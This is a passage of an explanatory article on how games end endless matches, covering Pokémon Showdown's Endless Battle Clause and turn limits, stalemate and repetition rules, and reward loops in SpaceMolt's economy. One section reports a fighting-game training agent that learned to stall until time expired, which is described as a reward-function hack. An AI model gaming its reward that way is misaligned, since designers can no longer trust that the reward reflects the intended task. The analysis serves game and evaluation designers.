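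Tea Guzzler gives an example using Poison Heal, an ability that makes poison restore one eighth of a Pokémon's maximum HP each turn instead of damaging it. If a trapped Pokémon with this ability has run out of PP and its opponent uses Protect every second turn, it takes recoil from Struggle only once every two turns. In that time it loses a quarter of its maximum HP and regains two eighths, so its HP ends up unchanged. The opponent restores its own PP with recycled Leppa Berries and becomes internally stale, but the Poison Heal user never does, because it had its ability from the start and has eaten no berry. The check therefore fails at step 5, and the battle continues.

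This loop depends on rounding, and it works if the Pokémon's HP is divisible by 16. With a slightly different total, the Pokémon doesn't recover all the HP it loses each time it uses Struggle. In the slowest case Tea Guzzler found, an Arceus lost 2 HP every two turns and would have taken about 286 turns to faint. That battle would eventually end, but hundreds of its turns would involve no real decisions.

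Other loops get past the same step:

- If both players restore their own Leppa Berries, both Pokémon are stale, but only internally.
- A Pokémon that heals when a Water move hits it needs no Heal Pulse. Its opponent can keep it alive by attacking it with Water, with some help from Leftovers, an item that restores a little HP every turn.
- In the second and third generations, Struggle costs the user a quarter of the damage it deals. Two Pokémon with Leftovers may heal faster than they lose HP this way, and then both Struggle for ever.

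Hackmons formats allow another loop because a Pokémon can have two copies of the same move. The simulator deducts PP only from the first copy, so the Pokémon may never have to Struggle. One participant described a battle in which both sides would have had to keep choosing Defog until turn 1,000.

The clause also triggers in battles that are not forced to be endless. In one battle it triggered on turn 115, although the trapped Pokémon, Eternatus, could still have escaped with a move that switches its user out, or fainted from an effect that was draining its HP. In another, shown by Tea Guzzler, a Gyarados had greatly increased attack and still had a strong damaging move available. It would eventually have run out of other moves and had to attack, but the server ended the battle first.

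The detection system can also penalize the wrong player. In one test, Gyarados's team included an Exeggutor with Harvest and a Sitrus Berry, a healing item that Pokémon often hold. Exeggutor never entered the battle, but its presence on the team caused a tie when its owner should have won. When Tea Guzzler replaced the berry with another item and repeated the test, the opponent lost as intended.

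Participants in the thread suggested several repairs:

- **List the dangerous abilities.** The server would recognize that an ability such as Poison Heal can support a loop, even if the Pokémon had it from the start. External staleness would mean that the player has no way to stop the loop, whoever caused it.
- **Blame only Pokémon that became stale.** An unused Exeggutor would no longer affect the result, though one that had used Harvest honestly still could.
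- **Look for repeated positions.** Chess lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs three times. One participant objected that Pokémon battles with a winner often include four or more switches in a row, so players would have to change how they play winnable games. That participant preferred to compare HP, PP and status conditions with those of fifty turns earlier.
- **Track total losses.** The server would treat both sides as stale if neither had a net loss of HP or PP over some period.

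The last two would catch many loops without listing specific moves, and might have the broadest coverage. But the confinement count had also tried to track progress, and pre warned that "regular progress" was hard to measure correctly. One participant also doubted that Showdown had the resources to store and compare past positions in all its battles.

Banning the Leppa Berry had little support, partly because the berry has a legitimate use with Revival Blessing, a move that revives a fainted teammate. Banning only the combination of the berry and Recycle wouldn't be enough. A player had already nearly created a loop with a Sableye holding the berry and a Gothitelle that trapped the opponent, and failed only because Struggle did too much damage. Zarel was open to changes but preferred to keep the current clause and add special cases. The participants did not agree on a final version, and the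 ninth-generation check described above includes none of the four proposals.

### Why the limit is 1,000 turns

Zarel accepted some gaps in pre's version because Showdown by then also had a 1,000-turn limit, which is separate from the clause and applies in every format. The limit was a response to complaints about battles in which switching was the best move for both players. A Pokémon with the ability Regenerator recovers HP whenever it switches out. If both teams have suitable Pokémon, neither can make progress, and whoever stops switching first may lose. The clause never triggers in these battles because neither player is healing the opponent's Pokémon or recycling berries.

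The server warns players at turn 500 and then every 100 turns, increasing to every ten turns from turn 900 and every turn from 990. The battle ends in a tie as soon as the turn number reaches 1,000, so the players complete 999 turns.

In *Endless Battle Clause in GSC (and RBY/RSE)*, pre remembered the 1,000-turn limit as arbitrary, but another participant gave a practical reason for it. At ten seconds a turn, 1,000 turns take about 2 hours 47 minutes, and 2,000 take more than five and a half hours, which few people would set aside for one match. A player who had reached the limit replied that the battle had taken two hours, or about seven seconds a turn, because decisions become simple in such long games.

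That player wanted a limit of 2,000 turns for the second generation, where a battle can progress slowly for a very long time. For example, Umbreon's Struggle takes 7% or 8% of some opponents' HP, while Leftovers restore 6.25% each turn. The opponent therefore loses only 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points a turn, and Umbreon needs roughly 57 to 133 uninterrupted turns to wear it down. In practice the opponent retreats to recover, and Umbreon has to start again. Others suggested letting players agree to ignore the limit, or pausing a tournament match at turn 1,000 and resuming it another day. Pre didn't object to a higher limit but wanted the same one for every generation.

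Long battles can also cause technical problems. In January 2006, two players on NetBattle, an earlier simulator, passed turns with failed uses of the move Recycle until turn 1,024, when the server crashed. Spectators had been waiting for that turn, and one advised saving the log just before it.

Some players have asked why Showdown needs the clause if every battle ends by turn 1,000. A participant in Tea Guzzler's thread answered that someone trapped in a loop might have to choose between playing for one or two hours to gain 4 rating points from a tie and forfeiting at once to lose 36. Many would forfeit, so the strategy would still win games. The clause shortens the wait and, if it correctly identifies the player who forced the endless battle, gives that player a loss instead of the tie that the turn limit alone would produce.

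Others would keep the clause and drop the limit. In *Time/turn limits on games*, a player argued that two people should be free to spend hours on a match if they want to, since the clause ought to stop endless switching anyway. However, the clause doesn't stop endless switching with Regenerator, because that ability causes no staleness.

Pre had objections to both positions. Pre hated the clause as "inelegant and artificial", found it annoying to implement, and disliked that someone might lose because of a bug in it. But pre also called it a "necessary evil", since the alternatives were to ban legitimate strategies or leave players trapped. The turn limit was at least a rule anyone could understand. Pre also wondered whether deciding if a Pokémon battle will end might be equivalent to the halting problem. That seems unlikely for standard battles, because HP and PP have maximum values.

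Some players avoided the wait for turn 1,000 by both letting their clocks run out. According to *regarding ties via simultaneous timeout on the ladder*, this produced a tie in two and a half minutes, whereas 1,000 turns took at least an hour even if both players only switched Pokémon. The matches counted towards qualification for a tournament with a time limit, so tying quickly let players fit in more games. Players have also proposed other limits. *Hammering out a Fifty Turn Rule proposal* suggests a draw after fifty turns without progress, and *Implementing a Turn Limit for BSS/VGC (pseudo-Game Time)* suggests shorter limits for certain other formats.

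### Which of these rules apply to agents

At the start of a battle, Showdown sends a bot the rules of the format it has entered. In the example in Pokémon Showdown's *Simulator protocol*, one line reads "Endless Battle Clause: Forcing endless battles is banned". The line doesn't include the conditions for applying the clause, so a bot can't learn from it that a recycled berry matters or that the clause has no effect before turn 101. When the battle ends, the server reports a win or a tie in a standard form but gives the explanation as ordinary text. A program that records only the result can't distinguish a tie under the clause from one at turn 1,000.

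Someone running a private server can switch the clause off by choosing a format without it, but the turn limit stays unless they change the code. *Porimon* (2026), a study of an agent based on a language model, used a local server and disabled Dynamax, a feature that temporarily makes a Pokémon much stronger. Disabling it doesn't affect either rule. The study used random teams, which make it hard to bring a team built to force an endless battle. If the model gave no valid answer after several attempts, the agent used its most powerful move, which also moved the battle towards an end because attacking spends PP.

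Time limits may matter more to agents that take longer to choose a move. *PokéChamp* (2025), which tested a language-model agent in a ninth-generation format, describes a limit of 15 seconds a turn and a total clock. A player who exceeds either automatically loses. At 15 seconds a turn, reaching turn 1,000 would take more than four hours, if the total clock allowed it, but two simple scripts could get there much sooner. It is unclear whether any agent competition has changed the clause or the turn limit, so entrants would need to check the format and the server's code.

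## Turn limits, stalemate rules and the play they encourage

An operator who can't predict whether a match will end can still stop it when a measurement, such as its length or the time since the last kill, reaches a set limit. Players then have a reason to influence that measurement to their advantage.

| Rule | What it measures | What it guarantees | How a player can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total turn limit | Turns since the start | An end by turn *N* | Stall until turn *N* when a draw or tiebreak beats fighting on |
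| Stalemate rule | Turns since the last progress, such as a kill | An end soon after progress stops | Stall for the set period, or supply cheap kills to prolong the match |
| Repetition rule | Whether the same state has occurred before | An end if the number of states is finite, though perhaps not soon | Change something trivial every turn |
| Clock per move | Time taken to choose | No long wait for any one move | Make useless moves promptly |
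| Rising damage | Time since the start | An end if the damage reaches somebody and outgrows all healing | Build for endurance and wait |
| Decision on points | Health or score at the cut-off | A winner, unless the scores are level, once another rule has stopped the match | Take a small lead and avoid fighting |

Only the total turn limit stops every match whatever the players do, provided that each turn finishes. However, it cuts off slow matches played in good faith as well as endless ones. A stalemate rule ends a match only after a set number of turns without some event, such as a kill, so a slow match can continue as long as those events keep occurring. If a match can contain at most *M* kills and the server allows *K* turns without one, the match ends within *K*(*M* + 1) turns. There is no such bound if destroyed players can return or new ones keep arriving.

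A stalemate rule can produce a winner instead of a draw. In the automatic battles described on SteamDB, the two leaders duel after 100 turns without an enemy minion dying. Play also speeds up slightly each turn after turn 25, which shortens the wait without reducing the number of turns. The developer said the changes were not meant to affect balance, but a forced duel favours whoever has the stronger leader, so a player could in theory build a team that only has to hold out for 100 turns. The rules must also ensure that the duel ends, because it might never do so if both leaders could heal faster than they hurt each other.

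### Clocks and rising damage

A time limit per move protects the server and the opponent from a slow program, but it doesn't limit the number of moves. One configuration of Stratega's *Arena*, a tool for running strategy-game agents against one another, allows 50 milliseconds per decision. An agent that exceeds this gets a warning, and it loses the battle if it gets more than five warnings or takes longer than 70 milliseconds once. Two agents that always used the full 50 milliseconds could still make more than 1.7 million decisions in a day.

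The same guide's sample log records a three-turn battle in which the agents made 64 decisions, so an operator who sets a turn limit needs to know how much can happen in one turn.

A clock for the whole match comes closer to a real limit, but only if moves take time. A program that answers in one millisecond can make 600,000 moves on a ten-minute clock. If the clock also adds a second after every move, as some chess clocks do, that program will never run out of time.

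StarCraft bot tournaments usually limit the number of frames (the game's smallest time steps) in a game and the time a bot can spend on each frame. The annual AIIDE competition has used a cap of 86,400 frames, or one hour of play at 24 frames a second. Because the cap is set in frames, it takes effect at the same point in the game however fast the computer runs it.

Raising damage each turn is meant to make a match end by itself. Suppose each side heals twice as much as it loses, and damage then grows by 5% a turn. After 15 turns damage has slightly more than doubled, so it exceeds the healing and health begins to fall. This works only if there is some damage to increase. If two agents stay out of range, or both use a stance in which they can't fire, the damage is zero and remains zero however much the server multiplies it. In those cases the growing damage has to come from the game itself,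 for example from a hazard that hits everyone.

Some games instead add enemies when a fight runs long. Star Sonata's *Space Clouds* records that the developers of this online space game removed an "enrage" from a boss fight, which had made extra frigates appear after 15 minutes. The notes give no reason for the change. Extra ships would work badly with a rule that counts time since the last kill, because destroying one can restart the count.

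### Why a changing counter hides a repeated position

To apply a repetition rule, the server has to remember every earlier position in the match. Programmers usually save space by storing a hash of each position, a short number computed from all the data in the state. The same data always gives the same hash, while a change of one digit almost always gives a different one. After each turn, the server does the following:

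1. It writes out the state, with every item in a fixed order.
2. It computes the hash.
3. It looks for that hash among the ones it has stored from this match.
4. If the hash is there, it counts a repetition. If not, it adds the hash to the list.

Two different states can share a hash by accident. With 64-bit hashes, the chance of this happening anywhere in a match of a million turns is about one in 37 million, and the server can rule out a false repetition by comparing the full states before ending the match. Each hash takes 8 bytes, so a Showdown battle that reached the 1,000-turn limit would need only about 8 kilobytes. Memory is therefore a weak reason not to add a repetition check there, though writing out the state every turn also takes processing time.

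If two ships return to exactly the same positions, hulls, shields and ammunition after six ticks, the server will miss the repetition if the state it hashes also contains the tick number. It hashes one state with "412" and another with "418", and gets different results. It will never find a repetition, because the tick number only goes up. Kill totals and timestamps can cause the same problem.

The server should hash only what can affect the rest of the match. It can usually leave out the tick number, but it has to include ammunition, because a match in which ammunition is running out isn't repeating. It should include anything that expires as time remaining. An effect that ends at tick 424 when the clock is at 412 has 12 ticks left, and so does one that ends at 430 when the clock is at 418, so both should be hashed as the same value.

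An outside participant who hashed SpaceMolt's replies to look for cycles would have to account for how the server formats them. According to SpaceMolt's patch notes, `get_state` has shown the tick at which each active buff expires since 28 November, and the participant would have to convert that to ticks remaining. The same release made the server list skills in a consistent order. Before that, two identical states could have produced different hashes because their skills were listed in different orders.

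Even if the server compares states perfectly, a repeated state proves that a match is endless only when the rules involve no chance and both players always respond to the same state in the same way. A shield that keeps refilling to its maximum, for example, will return the match to the same state many times before a lucky run of hits breaks it. Waiting for several repetitions, as chess does, reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

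A player can also avoid repetition easily. In SpaceMolt, a player with 500 rounds of ammunition who wastes one each ten-second tick can produce new states for 83 minutes, or longer with spare ammunition in the hold. The simplified pair of ships described earlier had almost ten billion possible combinations of hull, shield, ring and stance. A match between them must eventually repeat one, but this could take about 3,000 years.

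### SpaceMolt's 30-tick rule

SpaceMolt declares a battle a draw after 30 ticks (five minutes) without a kill. The other endings listed in its combat guide are victory, the destruction of both sides and escape. The guide gives no limit on a battle's total length.

In a fight between two ships, the stalemate rule effectively limits the length of the whole battle, since the first kill ends it. To win, the attacker has to remove an average of at least one thirtieth of the target's shield and hull each tick, after repairs and regeneration. A lone hunter who wears a creature down by a steady 2% a tick would need 50 ticks to kill it, so the battle ends in a draw even though the hunter was winning.

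In a larger battle, occasional kills can make the fight much longer. With *n* ships and no arrivals, at most *n* − 2 kills can happen while both sides still have a ship, and each can come almost 30 ticks after the last. The battle therefore lasts at most 30(*n* − 1) ticks, which is 95 minutes for 20 ships and about 16 and a half hours for 200, though only extreme cases would come close to these limits.

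That bound no longer holds when new ships can join the battle, because each one can restart the count if it is destroyed, though its arrival alone does not. SpaceMolt's rules make arrivals common. The server automatically calls in each side's fleet, faction and mutual allies from anywhere in the system, and pilots can also join automatically when they undock or jump in. The server doesn't call back a pilot who has left the battle. It calls nobody into arena matches, so the bound should hold there.

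Keeping a battle open on purpose would take one death every 30 ticks, or about 290 a day. A swarm could sustain that because the game replaces destroyed starter ships for free, but the ships would still have to get back in time. The guide doesn't specify whether a destroyed pilot may rejoin the same battle manually, or what counts as a kill. If losing a drone counts, a swarm might be able to keep the battle open without any pilots dying.

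On 3 September SpaceMolt stopped destroyed pirates from returning to the same conflict in a new ship. Before then, a pirate stronghold could in principle have supplied a battle with kills indefinitely, although the release note doesn't mention a battle where this happened. A rule that counts only kills can also miss other kinds of progress. Until the developers changed how the server reported captures on 2 September, it recorded a battle as a stalemate when a boarding party took a ship intact, even though one side had clearly won.

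Attacking again after the draw is an easier way to prolong a conflict than sacrificing ships, and the combat guide mentions no waiting period. This may explain how players got trapped in the frontier fight that SpaceMolt changed on 26 November, since the fix gave them a short window to leave before the machines could engage them again. But it is unclear from the patch note whether the machines had been restarting fights that the stalemate rule ended, or whether new machines had kept arriving and prevented the count from reaching 30.

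Escaping in SpaceMolt is meant to save pilots from having to wait. In the July version of the guide, only ships faster than their enemies could use the three-tick escape. Under the current rules, a ship far ahead of every pursuer can leave after one tick.

A warp disruptor can block an escape, but it holds only one ship and works only up to a zone distance of 5. Two ships on opposite sides of the outer ring are at distance 6, so neither can hold the other. The attacker can close that gap by moving in one ring, and the defender has no ring farther out to retreat to.

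Disruptors don't stop the stalemate count, so a trapped ship still gets a draw if it survives 30 ticks without anyone dying. The guide's list of what `get_battle_status` reports includes progress towards an escape but not the number of ticks since the last kill, so an agent has to count them itself.

It is unclear when SpaceMolt introduced the rule. It isn't in the notes for 18 February, when the game added rings and stances, but it was in the guide by July. There is no evidence that the developers added it after seeing an endless fight, and they may have included it as a precaution.

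### Running out the clock

A limit changes what players try to do, even if nobody told them about it. DIAMBRA_AIArena, an account run by a project for training agents on fighting games, described an agent that learned to let the time expire. Through trial and error, it found a sequence of moves, apparently pacing back and forth, that kept the game's scripted opponent from attacking effectively. Its trainers had set no specific reward for using up the time, but the tactic led to more reward in the long run.

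When the project ran a program that took no actions, the opponent chased and killed it. The agent had therefore found a weakness in how the opponent decided when to attack, and the time limit made that weakness useful. This is one agent against one scripted opponent, and the post gives no figure for how often it happened. In the same discussion, gwern called running out the clock "a classic reward-function hack", meaning a way to collect reward without doing what the designer wanted.

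A player's incentive to stall depends on what a draw is worth. The earlier calculation valued an unfinished fight halfway between a win and a loss, so the weaker player does better by stalling. More generally, if a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as *d*, a player prefers to stall when the chance of winning a fight to the finish is below *d*. If *d* is above one half, two evenly matched players may both prefer a draw. Football leagues that give three points for a win and one for a draw set *d* at one third, so under that scoring a player prefers to stall only when the chance of winning is below one in three.

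Deciding a match on points when time runs out gives the trailing player a reason to attack, because they will otherwise lose. But it gives the leader an equally strong reason to avoid a fight, and if the leader can stay out of reach, the rest of the match cannot change the result.

Chessplosion, an action game based on chess, changed its stalemate scoring because of the play it encouraged. According to the game's *Update v2345*, the first stalemate in a match used to give no points, and each later one gave both players a point. Now the first three give no points, and nobody can win the match through a stalemate. If the first player to reach a set score wins, the old rule let a player who was one point short get the last point by stalling, but it also guaranteed that a match of only stalemates would end. Under the new rules, two players who are each one point short could presumably keep drawing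 forever.

An operator can also try to identify the player who stalled. In *Sect of Blades*, Keroc (2023) announced "rudimentary stall detection" for ranked duels in the online text game Aetolia. If the system finds that a player stalled in a drawn match, the opponent gets the win, while other draws stand. The announcement doesn't define stalling, which makes the rule harder to exploit but also leaves honest defensive players unsure what is allowed.

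Players may respond differently to a limit in turns than to one in minutes. The thread *Implementing a Turn Limit for BSS/VGC (pseudo-Game Time)* concerns two official Pokémon formats that go to a tiebreak after 20 minutes. Showdown doesn't reproduce that timer, because doing so would require the length of every animation. DragonWhale, who opened the thread, proposed a limit of 25 or 30 turns instead. At 40 seconds a turn, 30 turns take 20 minutes.

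In the thread *Implementing a Turn Limit for BSS/VGC (pseudo-Game Time)*, an opponent of the proposal argued that turn limits help defensive teams. A team tournament tried limits of 40 turns one year and 30 another, and most players felt that stalling got stronger. A player who knows which turn will be last can plan exactly when to heal and attack. With a clock, the last turn is uncertain, and players have to decide when to spend their thinking time. DragonWhale replied that the difference is small, because the official games warn players when three minutes remain, and whoever is ahead then uses the full time on every move. No one in the thread had counted the turns in matches that ran out of time, so both sides were arguing from experience.

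DragonWhale also pointed out that the lack of a limit affects play. Gothitelle was the fifteenth most used Pokémon in Showdown's version of the singles format but 117th in the official game. Its usual moveset wins slowly, by exhausting the opponent's moves and building up its own strength, and the official game's 20-minute timer makes that nearly impossible. DragonWhale admitted that a few dedicated players could have inflated the Showdown figure. Even so, an operator who adds a limit late may take away a strategy that players rely on.

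### How long the limit should be

Suppose a server starts two matches a minute and a normal match lasts ten minutes. If 1% of matches never end, about 20 normal matches are in progress at any time, and about 29 endless matches start each day. Because nothing removes the endless matches, they outnumber the normal ones in less than 17 hours. After a week there are about 200 of them.

A limit of *L* minutes stops each endless match *L* minutes after it starts, so an average of 0.02 × *L* of them are running at any time. With a 60-minute limit, that average is 1.2, which adds only about 6% to the server's load from normal matches if an endless match uses as much processing time as a normal one.

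The limit also cuts off some normal matches, and how many depends on how much their lengths vary. For example, if normal matches average ten minutes and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, meaning a match is just as likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted, then the share that would run past *L* minutes is *e*^(−*L*/10).

| Limit | Endless matches running, on average | Honest matches cut off |
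|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | about 142 a day |
| 60 minutes | 1.2 | about 7 a day |
| 120 minutes | 2.4 | about one every two months |

The longer limit is clearly better for the server here. Raising it from 60 minutes to 120 adds barely one match to the number running at once and keeps seven legitimate matches a day from being cut off. But a player trapped in an endless match has to wait another hour and faces more pressure to forfeit. A stalemate rule with a short period can release most trapped players early, so the long total limit is needed only for matches in which something keeps restarting the stalemate count.

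Real matches may not follow this distribution. If a game has a style of play that takes hours, a limit that looks generous for the average match will cut off nearly everyone who plays that way. Keroc had Aetolia's stall detector collect data for a couple of months before letting it decide any results. An operator can test a turn limit the same way by recording which matches it would have ended and checking whether they were still making progress.

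## Rewards that can be collected without limit

A turn limit ends each match, but it doesn't stop a player from starting another one for the same reward. The harm from such a reward loop depends on how much each repetition earns, how fast players can repeat it and how many of them do.

### Profit per cycle, cycle time and number of agents

Suppose one cycle pays a reward *r*, costs *c* in fuel, fees and lost goods, and takes *T* hours. If *N* agents repeat it without getting in one another's way, together they earn

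*N* × (*r* − *c*) / *T* credits an hour.

If a loop earns 10 credits a minute, a person who gives up after half an hour makes 300 credits, so the loop looks harmless to a designer who imagines a person playing it. A program that runs the loop all day makes 14,400 credits, and 100 such programs make 1.44 million.

The damage also depends on where the money comes from. *Astromech Stats*, a post on the game designer Raph Koster's website, describes the "faucet-drain" economy of the online game Star Wars Galaxies. The game creates money when it pays players (the faucet) and deletes money when they pay the game (the drain). Trades between players only move existing money. A loop that takes money from another player stops when that player runs out, while a loop that draws on a faucet can continue forever.

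### Missions that paid 4,000 credits each time

Before version 0.96.0, SpaceMolt players could repeat three exploration missions without limit: Local Sector Survey, Deep Space Cartography and Beyond the Edge. The developers described the job as "jump to two systems and collect 4,000 credits forever" and called it a "money printer". On 17 February 2026, they made all three missions one-time.

To see how much a swarm could have made, assume that:

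- 100 agents repeat the mission without a break.
- Each cycle takes ten minutes.
- Each cycle pays 4,000 credits and costs nothing.

Each agent then completes six cycles an hour and earns 4,000 credits per cycle, so the swarm of 100 earns 2.4 million credits an hour. SpaceMolt had 28.8 million credits in circulation on 18 February, so the swarm would have doubled the money supply in 12 hours.

A cycle probably takes less than ten minutes. In early March a standard jump took two ticks, according to SpaceMolt's patch notes, so two jumps out and two back would take 80 seconds. With a few more ticks to accept the mission, undock and dock, a cycle could take about two minutes, not counting travel within a system. At that speed, the same 100 agents would need less than two and a half hours.

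Nobody had done this on anything like that scale. Twelve hours of the assumed loop would take at least 14,400 jumps, but SpaceMolt recorded only 11,173 jumps by all players in its first eighteen days. Players had taken 875 missions of all kinds, and 343 were still active. Even if the other 532 had each paid 4,000 credits, they would have created 2.1 million credits, about 7% of the money in circulation. The developers seem to have closed the loop before it did much damage.

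The 12-hour figure also depends on how the developers counted money. A day later, SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) gave a total of 179.9 million credits across wallets, storage and escrow (money set aside to pay for open orders). The lower figure may have left some of these out, but neither post explains the difference. With the higher figure as the starting supply, the swarm would need about 75 hours to double it.

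Players who never use the loop can still lose from it. Someone with 288,000 credits had 1% of the lower total, and would have 0.5% once it doubled. Players set the prices on SpaceMolt's exchange, so prices could roughly double too if the new credits were spent on the same supply of goods. SpaceMolt's *Taxes & the Economy* says the server now measures inflation by comparing average prices from week to week. Developers can also track the money supply. A graph in *NCC Inflation* (Michi, 2022) showed that the online trading game Prosperous Universe had about twice as much of one currency as of the others, though the cause can't be determined from the graph alone.

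The February fix left other repeatable missions alone, including mining contracts, pirate bounties and crafting jobs, because "those require actual work". But work deters programs less than it deters people, so a mining contract is harder for an agent to exploit than the exploration missions only if it takes longer, uses up something valuable or risks the loss of the ship. The day after the fix, the developers added 105 missions, including repeatable supply runs meant to provide "steady income". They objected only to repeated rewards that required almost no work.

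### Stock that refills and goods that double

In the missions, the server created too much money. It can also create too many goods.

On 28 June, SpaceMolt version 0.450.1 fixed a bug in the ship market at pirate strongholds that let a listing reappear without limit each time a player bought the ship. The patch notes mention only that the listings cluttered the market. The buyer still had to pay each time, so endless stock creates a reward loop only if the buyer can sell the ship for more.

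A trader who buys cheaply in one place and sells in another normally runs out of cheap stock. When a listing always returns, only demand limits the trade. The game's empires were possible buyers. According to SpaceMolt, they had been willing since May to buy ships from players for up to the cost of building the same class. But they wanted only certain classes, at their own shipyards, which would have limited even a profitable trade. The patch notes don't report anyone making money this way.

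A different bug copied ship modules, the weapons and equipment fitted to a ship. When a player gave away a ship or listed it for sale with its standard modules installed, the player received a second set. SpaceMolt fixed this on 13 April without explaining the cause, but a change two weeks earlier suggests one. From 30 March, SpaceMolt automatically refitted every ship that a player listed or gave away:

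1. The server moved the installed modules into the owner's storage.
2. It installed the standard modules for that class of ship.

If the server created the modules in step 2 instead of taking them out of storage, a ship that already had the standard set would give its owner an extra set. Two characters could then pass the same ship back and forth and collect modules every time.

Players could also refit a ship themselves for free at any shipyard. If that command worked the same way, one character could have produced a new set every tick, or 360 sets an hour. The April release that fixed the copying also limited the command to ships with outdated statistics, which would have closed this loop too. The notes contain no sign that anyone used either method.

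### Insuring a ship that costs nothing

SpaceMolt introduced ship insurance on 18 February. A policy covered 80% of the cost of replacing a destroyed ship, and the premium depended on the class of ship and the player's combat history. If the ship is worth *V*, the premium is *q* and the player pays *C* for a replacement, then losing the ship on purpose earns

0.8*V* − *q* − *C*.

For an ordinary ship, *C* equals *V*, so the player loses 0.2*V* plus the premium. This is why an insurer covers less than the full value. But SpaceMolt replaces a destroyed starter ship for free, so *C* is zero and the player gains 0.8*V* − *q*. If the premium was lower than the payout, a player could buy a policy, self-destruct, collect the money, respawn in a new ship and insure it again.

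For example, if a ship were valued at 1,000 credits and the premium were 100, a player who paid for the replacement would lose 300 credits, while one who got it for free would make 700. These amounts are assumptions, and the patch notes don't give the premium for a starter ship. A premium that rose with each loss could have ended the loop after a few cycles, at least until the owner switched to a new character. Nothing in the notes indicates that anyone did this with insurance, although the Kurarin swarm had destroyed its own ships to collect the free modules that came with respawning.

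Rewards for recovering wrecks could have made it profitable to lose even ordinary ships. SpaceMolt's insurance paid 80% of the price of a new ship, and the bounty on a recovery mission was at first 30% of that payout. If one character lost an insured ship and another character with the same owner earned the bounty, together they would receive 104% of the price of a new ship, before subtracting the premium. Later the same day, SpaceMolt cut the bounty to 10% of the payout, which lowered the total to 88%. The developers said the new rate better matched the wreck's salvage value and didn't mention the possibility of one owner collecting both payments. It is unclear whether the rules let an owner do this.

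Version 0.103.2, which cut the bounty, also stopped the insurer from paying out more credits than it had. This limited what any loop could take, but it applied equally to players who crashed on purpose and players who lost a fight. An honest player who had paid every premium and was owed 16,000 credits would receive only 10,000 if that was all the insurer had left.

Some players did receive too little. On 1 April, six weeks later, version 0.265.4 removed the cap, and SpaceMolt paid the players what they were still owed. The same release made starter ships uninsurable, with the stated reason that insurance on them "has no value" because they are replaced for free. That is nearly true for an honest player, but a payout on a free ship would still have been a profit. If starter ships had remained insurable, removing the cap would have let that loop pay out without limit.

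Other insurance rules affect the profit from a loss. Since March, SpaceMolt has valued modules at the market price of their materials and excluded any that players can't craft. This ties the payout to the cost of a replacement. In July, according to SpaceMolt (2026), the developers corrected the kill counts the insurer uses to judge risk.

Freight insurance has a similar problem, because a package can come back after the insurer has paid for its loss. A shipper could hire one of its own characters, have that character fail to deliver, claim the insurance and then recover the goods. In November, SpaceMolt let shippers reclaim undelivered packages and, in the same release, required them to repay the insurance when they did. If a shipper can't repay in full, the rest becomes a debt.

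### How to close a loop

The remedies differ in how much profit they leave. The table shows each remedy applied to the 4,000-credit mission, again with 100 agents and a ten-minute cycle. The reward comes from SpaceMolt, and the other numbers are examples.

| Remedy | Example rule | What 100 agents can earn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeat without limit | 57.6 million a day | Grows with every extra agent |
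| One-time reward | One payment per character | 400,000 in total | New characters can collect it again |
| Cooldown | One payment an hour | 9.6 million a day | Slows the loop without ending it |
| Diminishing returns | Each repeat pays half as much | At most 800,000 in total | New characters start at the full rate |
| Cost | Each attempt costs 1,000 | 43.2 million a day | Does too little if the fee is below the reward |
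| Depletion | 100 payments a day for everyone | 400,000 a day | A swarm can take them all |
| Conservation check | Flag money created without permission | 57.6 million a day | The mission has permission to create money |

One-time rewards work well when creating a character is difficult, but when it's easy, an agent can collect them repeatedly by registering new characters. New SpaceMolt characters also start with some credits, and SpaceMolt reported in April that a wave of new bot accounts holding only those credits had pulled down the median wealth. An operator can instead give each reward once per owner, if the server can reliably tell which characters have the same owner.

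A cooldown sets a minimum for *T*. It suits rewards that players should be able to earn regularly, but an owner can get around it by adding characters. SpaceMolt (2026) reports that in April the developers limited each player to one distress call an hour. They gave no reason. In the same release, they stopped sending the calls to offline players.

Diminishing returns keep the total finite only if the reward never recovers. In February, SpaceMolt's stations began adjusting their prices about every five minutes, offering 2% less for an item after players met the demand for it and 3% more after they didn't. Thirty-five consecutive reductions would halve the price in just under three hours, but about two hours of unmet demand would double it again. A seller could therefore keep the price roughly steady by selling in only three of every five periods. The station's budget is a firmer limit. Each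 station manager started with a million credits and, according to SpaceMolt, can't create more, so a player who exploits one is drawing on a fixed budget.

A cost has to be large enough to cancel the reward and hard for players to avoid. SpaceMolt charges a fee to list goods for sale, but players could once list something at a low price and raise the price later without paying more. In March, SpaceMolt added a 1% fee on price increases, so raising an order's value from 100 credits to 100,000 now costs 999 credits. Taxes are less useful against loops, because a tax below 100% of the profit still leaves some profit. SpaceMolt's taxes also miss some loops, because they apply to mission rewards but not to insurance payouts or gifts.

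Depletion is the only rule in the table that stops extra agents from adding to the total. If a deposit holds *S* units and regrows by *g* an hour, all the miners together can take at most *S* + *g* × *t* units in *t* hours. This limit matters only if the deposit regrows more slowly than agents can mine it. In March, SpaceMolt found that common and uncommon deposits "were refilling faster than they could be mined" and halved their regrowth rate. Two weeks later, it cut the rate by roughly another factor of ten, to about a twentieth of the original. The drawback of depletion is that a swarm can strip a deposit before anyone else arrives.

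A storage cap is weaker because it limits how much a player can hold at once, not how much they can collect over time. According to SpaceMolt, its production facilities kept producing past the cap until May. They now stop when storage is full but start again once the owner sells or moves the goods.

A conservation check compares the totals before and after each command. The amount of anything in the game should change only by what the server deliberately created or destroyed:

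new total = old total + created − destroyed

This check would catch the copied modules, because giving away a ship isn't supposed to create anything. It would also catch a transfer that only half succeeds. Until 19 February, SpaceMolt could save one side of a faction storage transfer without the other, so an item might have ended up in both places or in neither. The developers fixed this by making the database save both changes or neither. Logs help with the check, and since June SpaceMolt has recorded every credit that enters or leaves a player's wallet or a faction's treasury.

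Checking value is harder than counting items, because recycling is meant to turn one thing into another. In November, SpaceMolt changed its salvage rules so that a lost part yields scrap worth as much as the part. It also added a machine that turns one steel plate into six pieces of salvage metal, each with a base value of 3 credits. The output therefore has a base value of 18 credits, but players set the market prices. If steel plates sold for much less than six pieces of salvage metal, players could profit by grinding plates into salvage metal until prices adjusted, even though the recipe was working correctly.

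### Learning agents that looped for points

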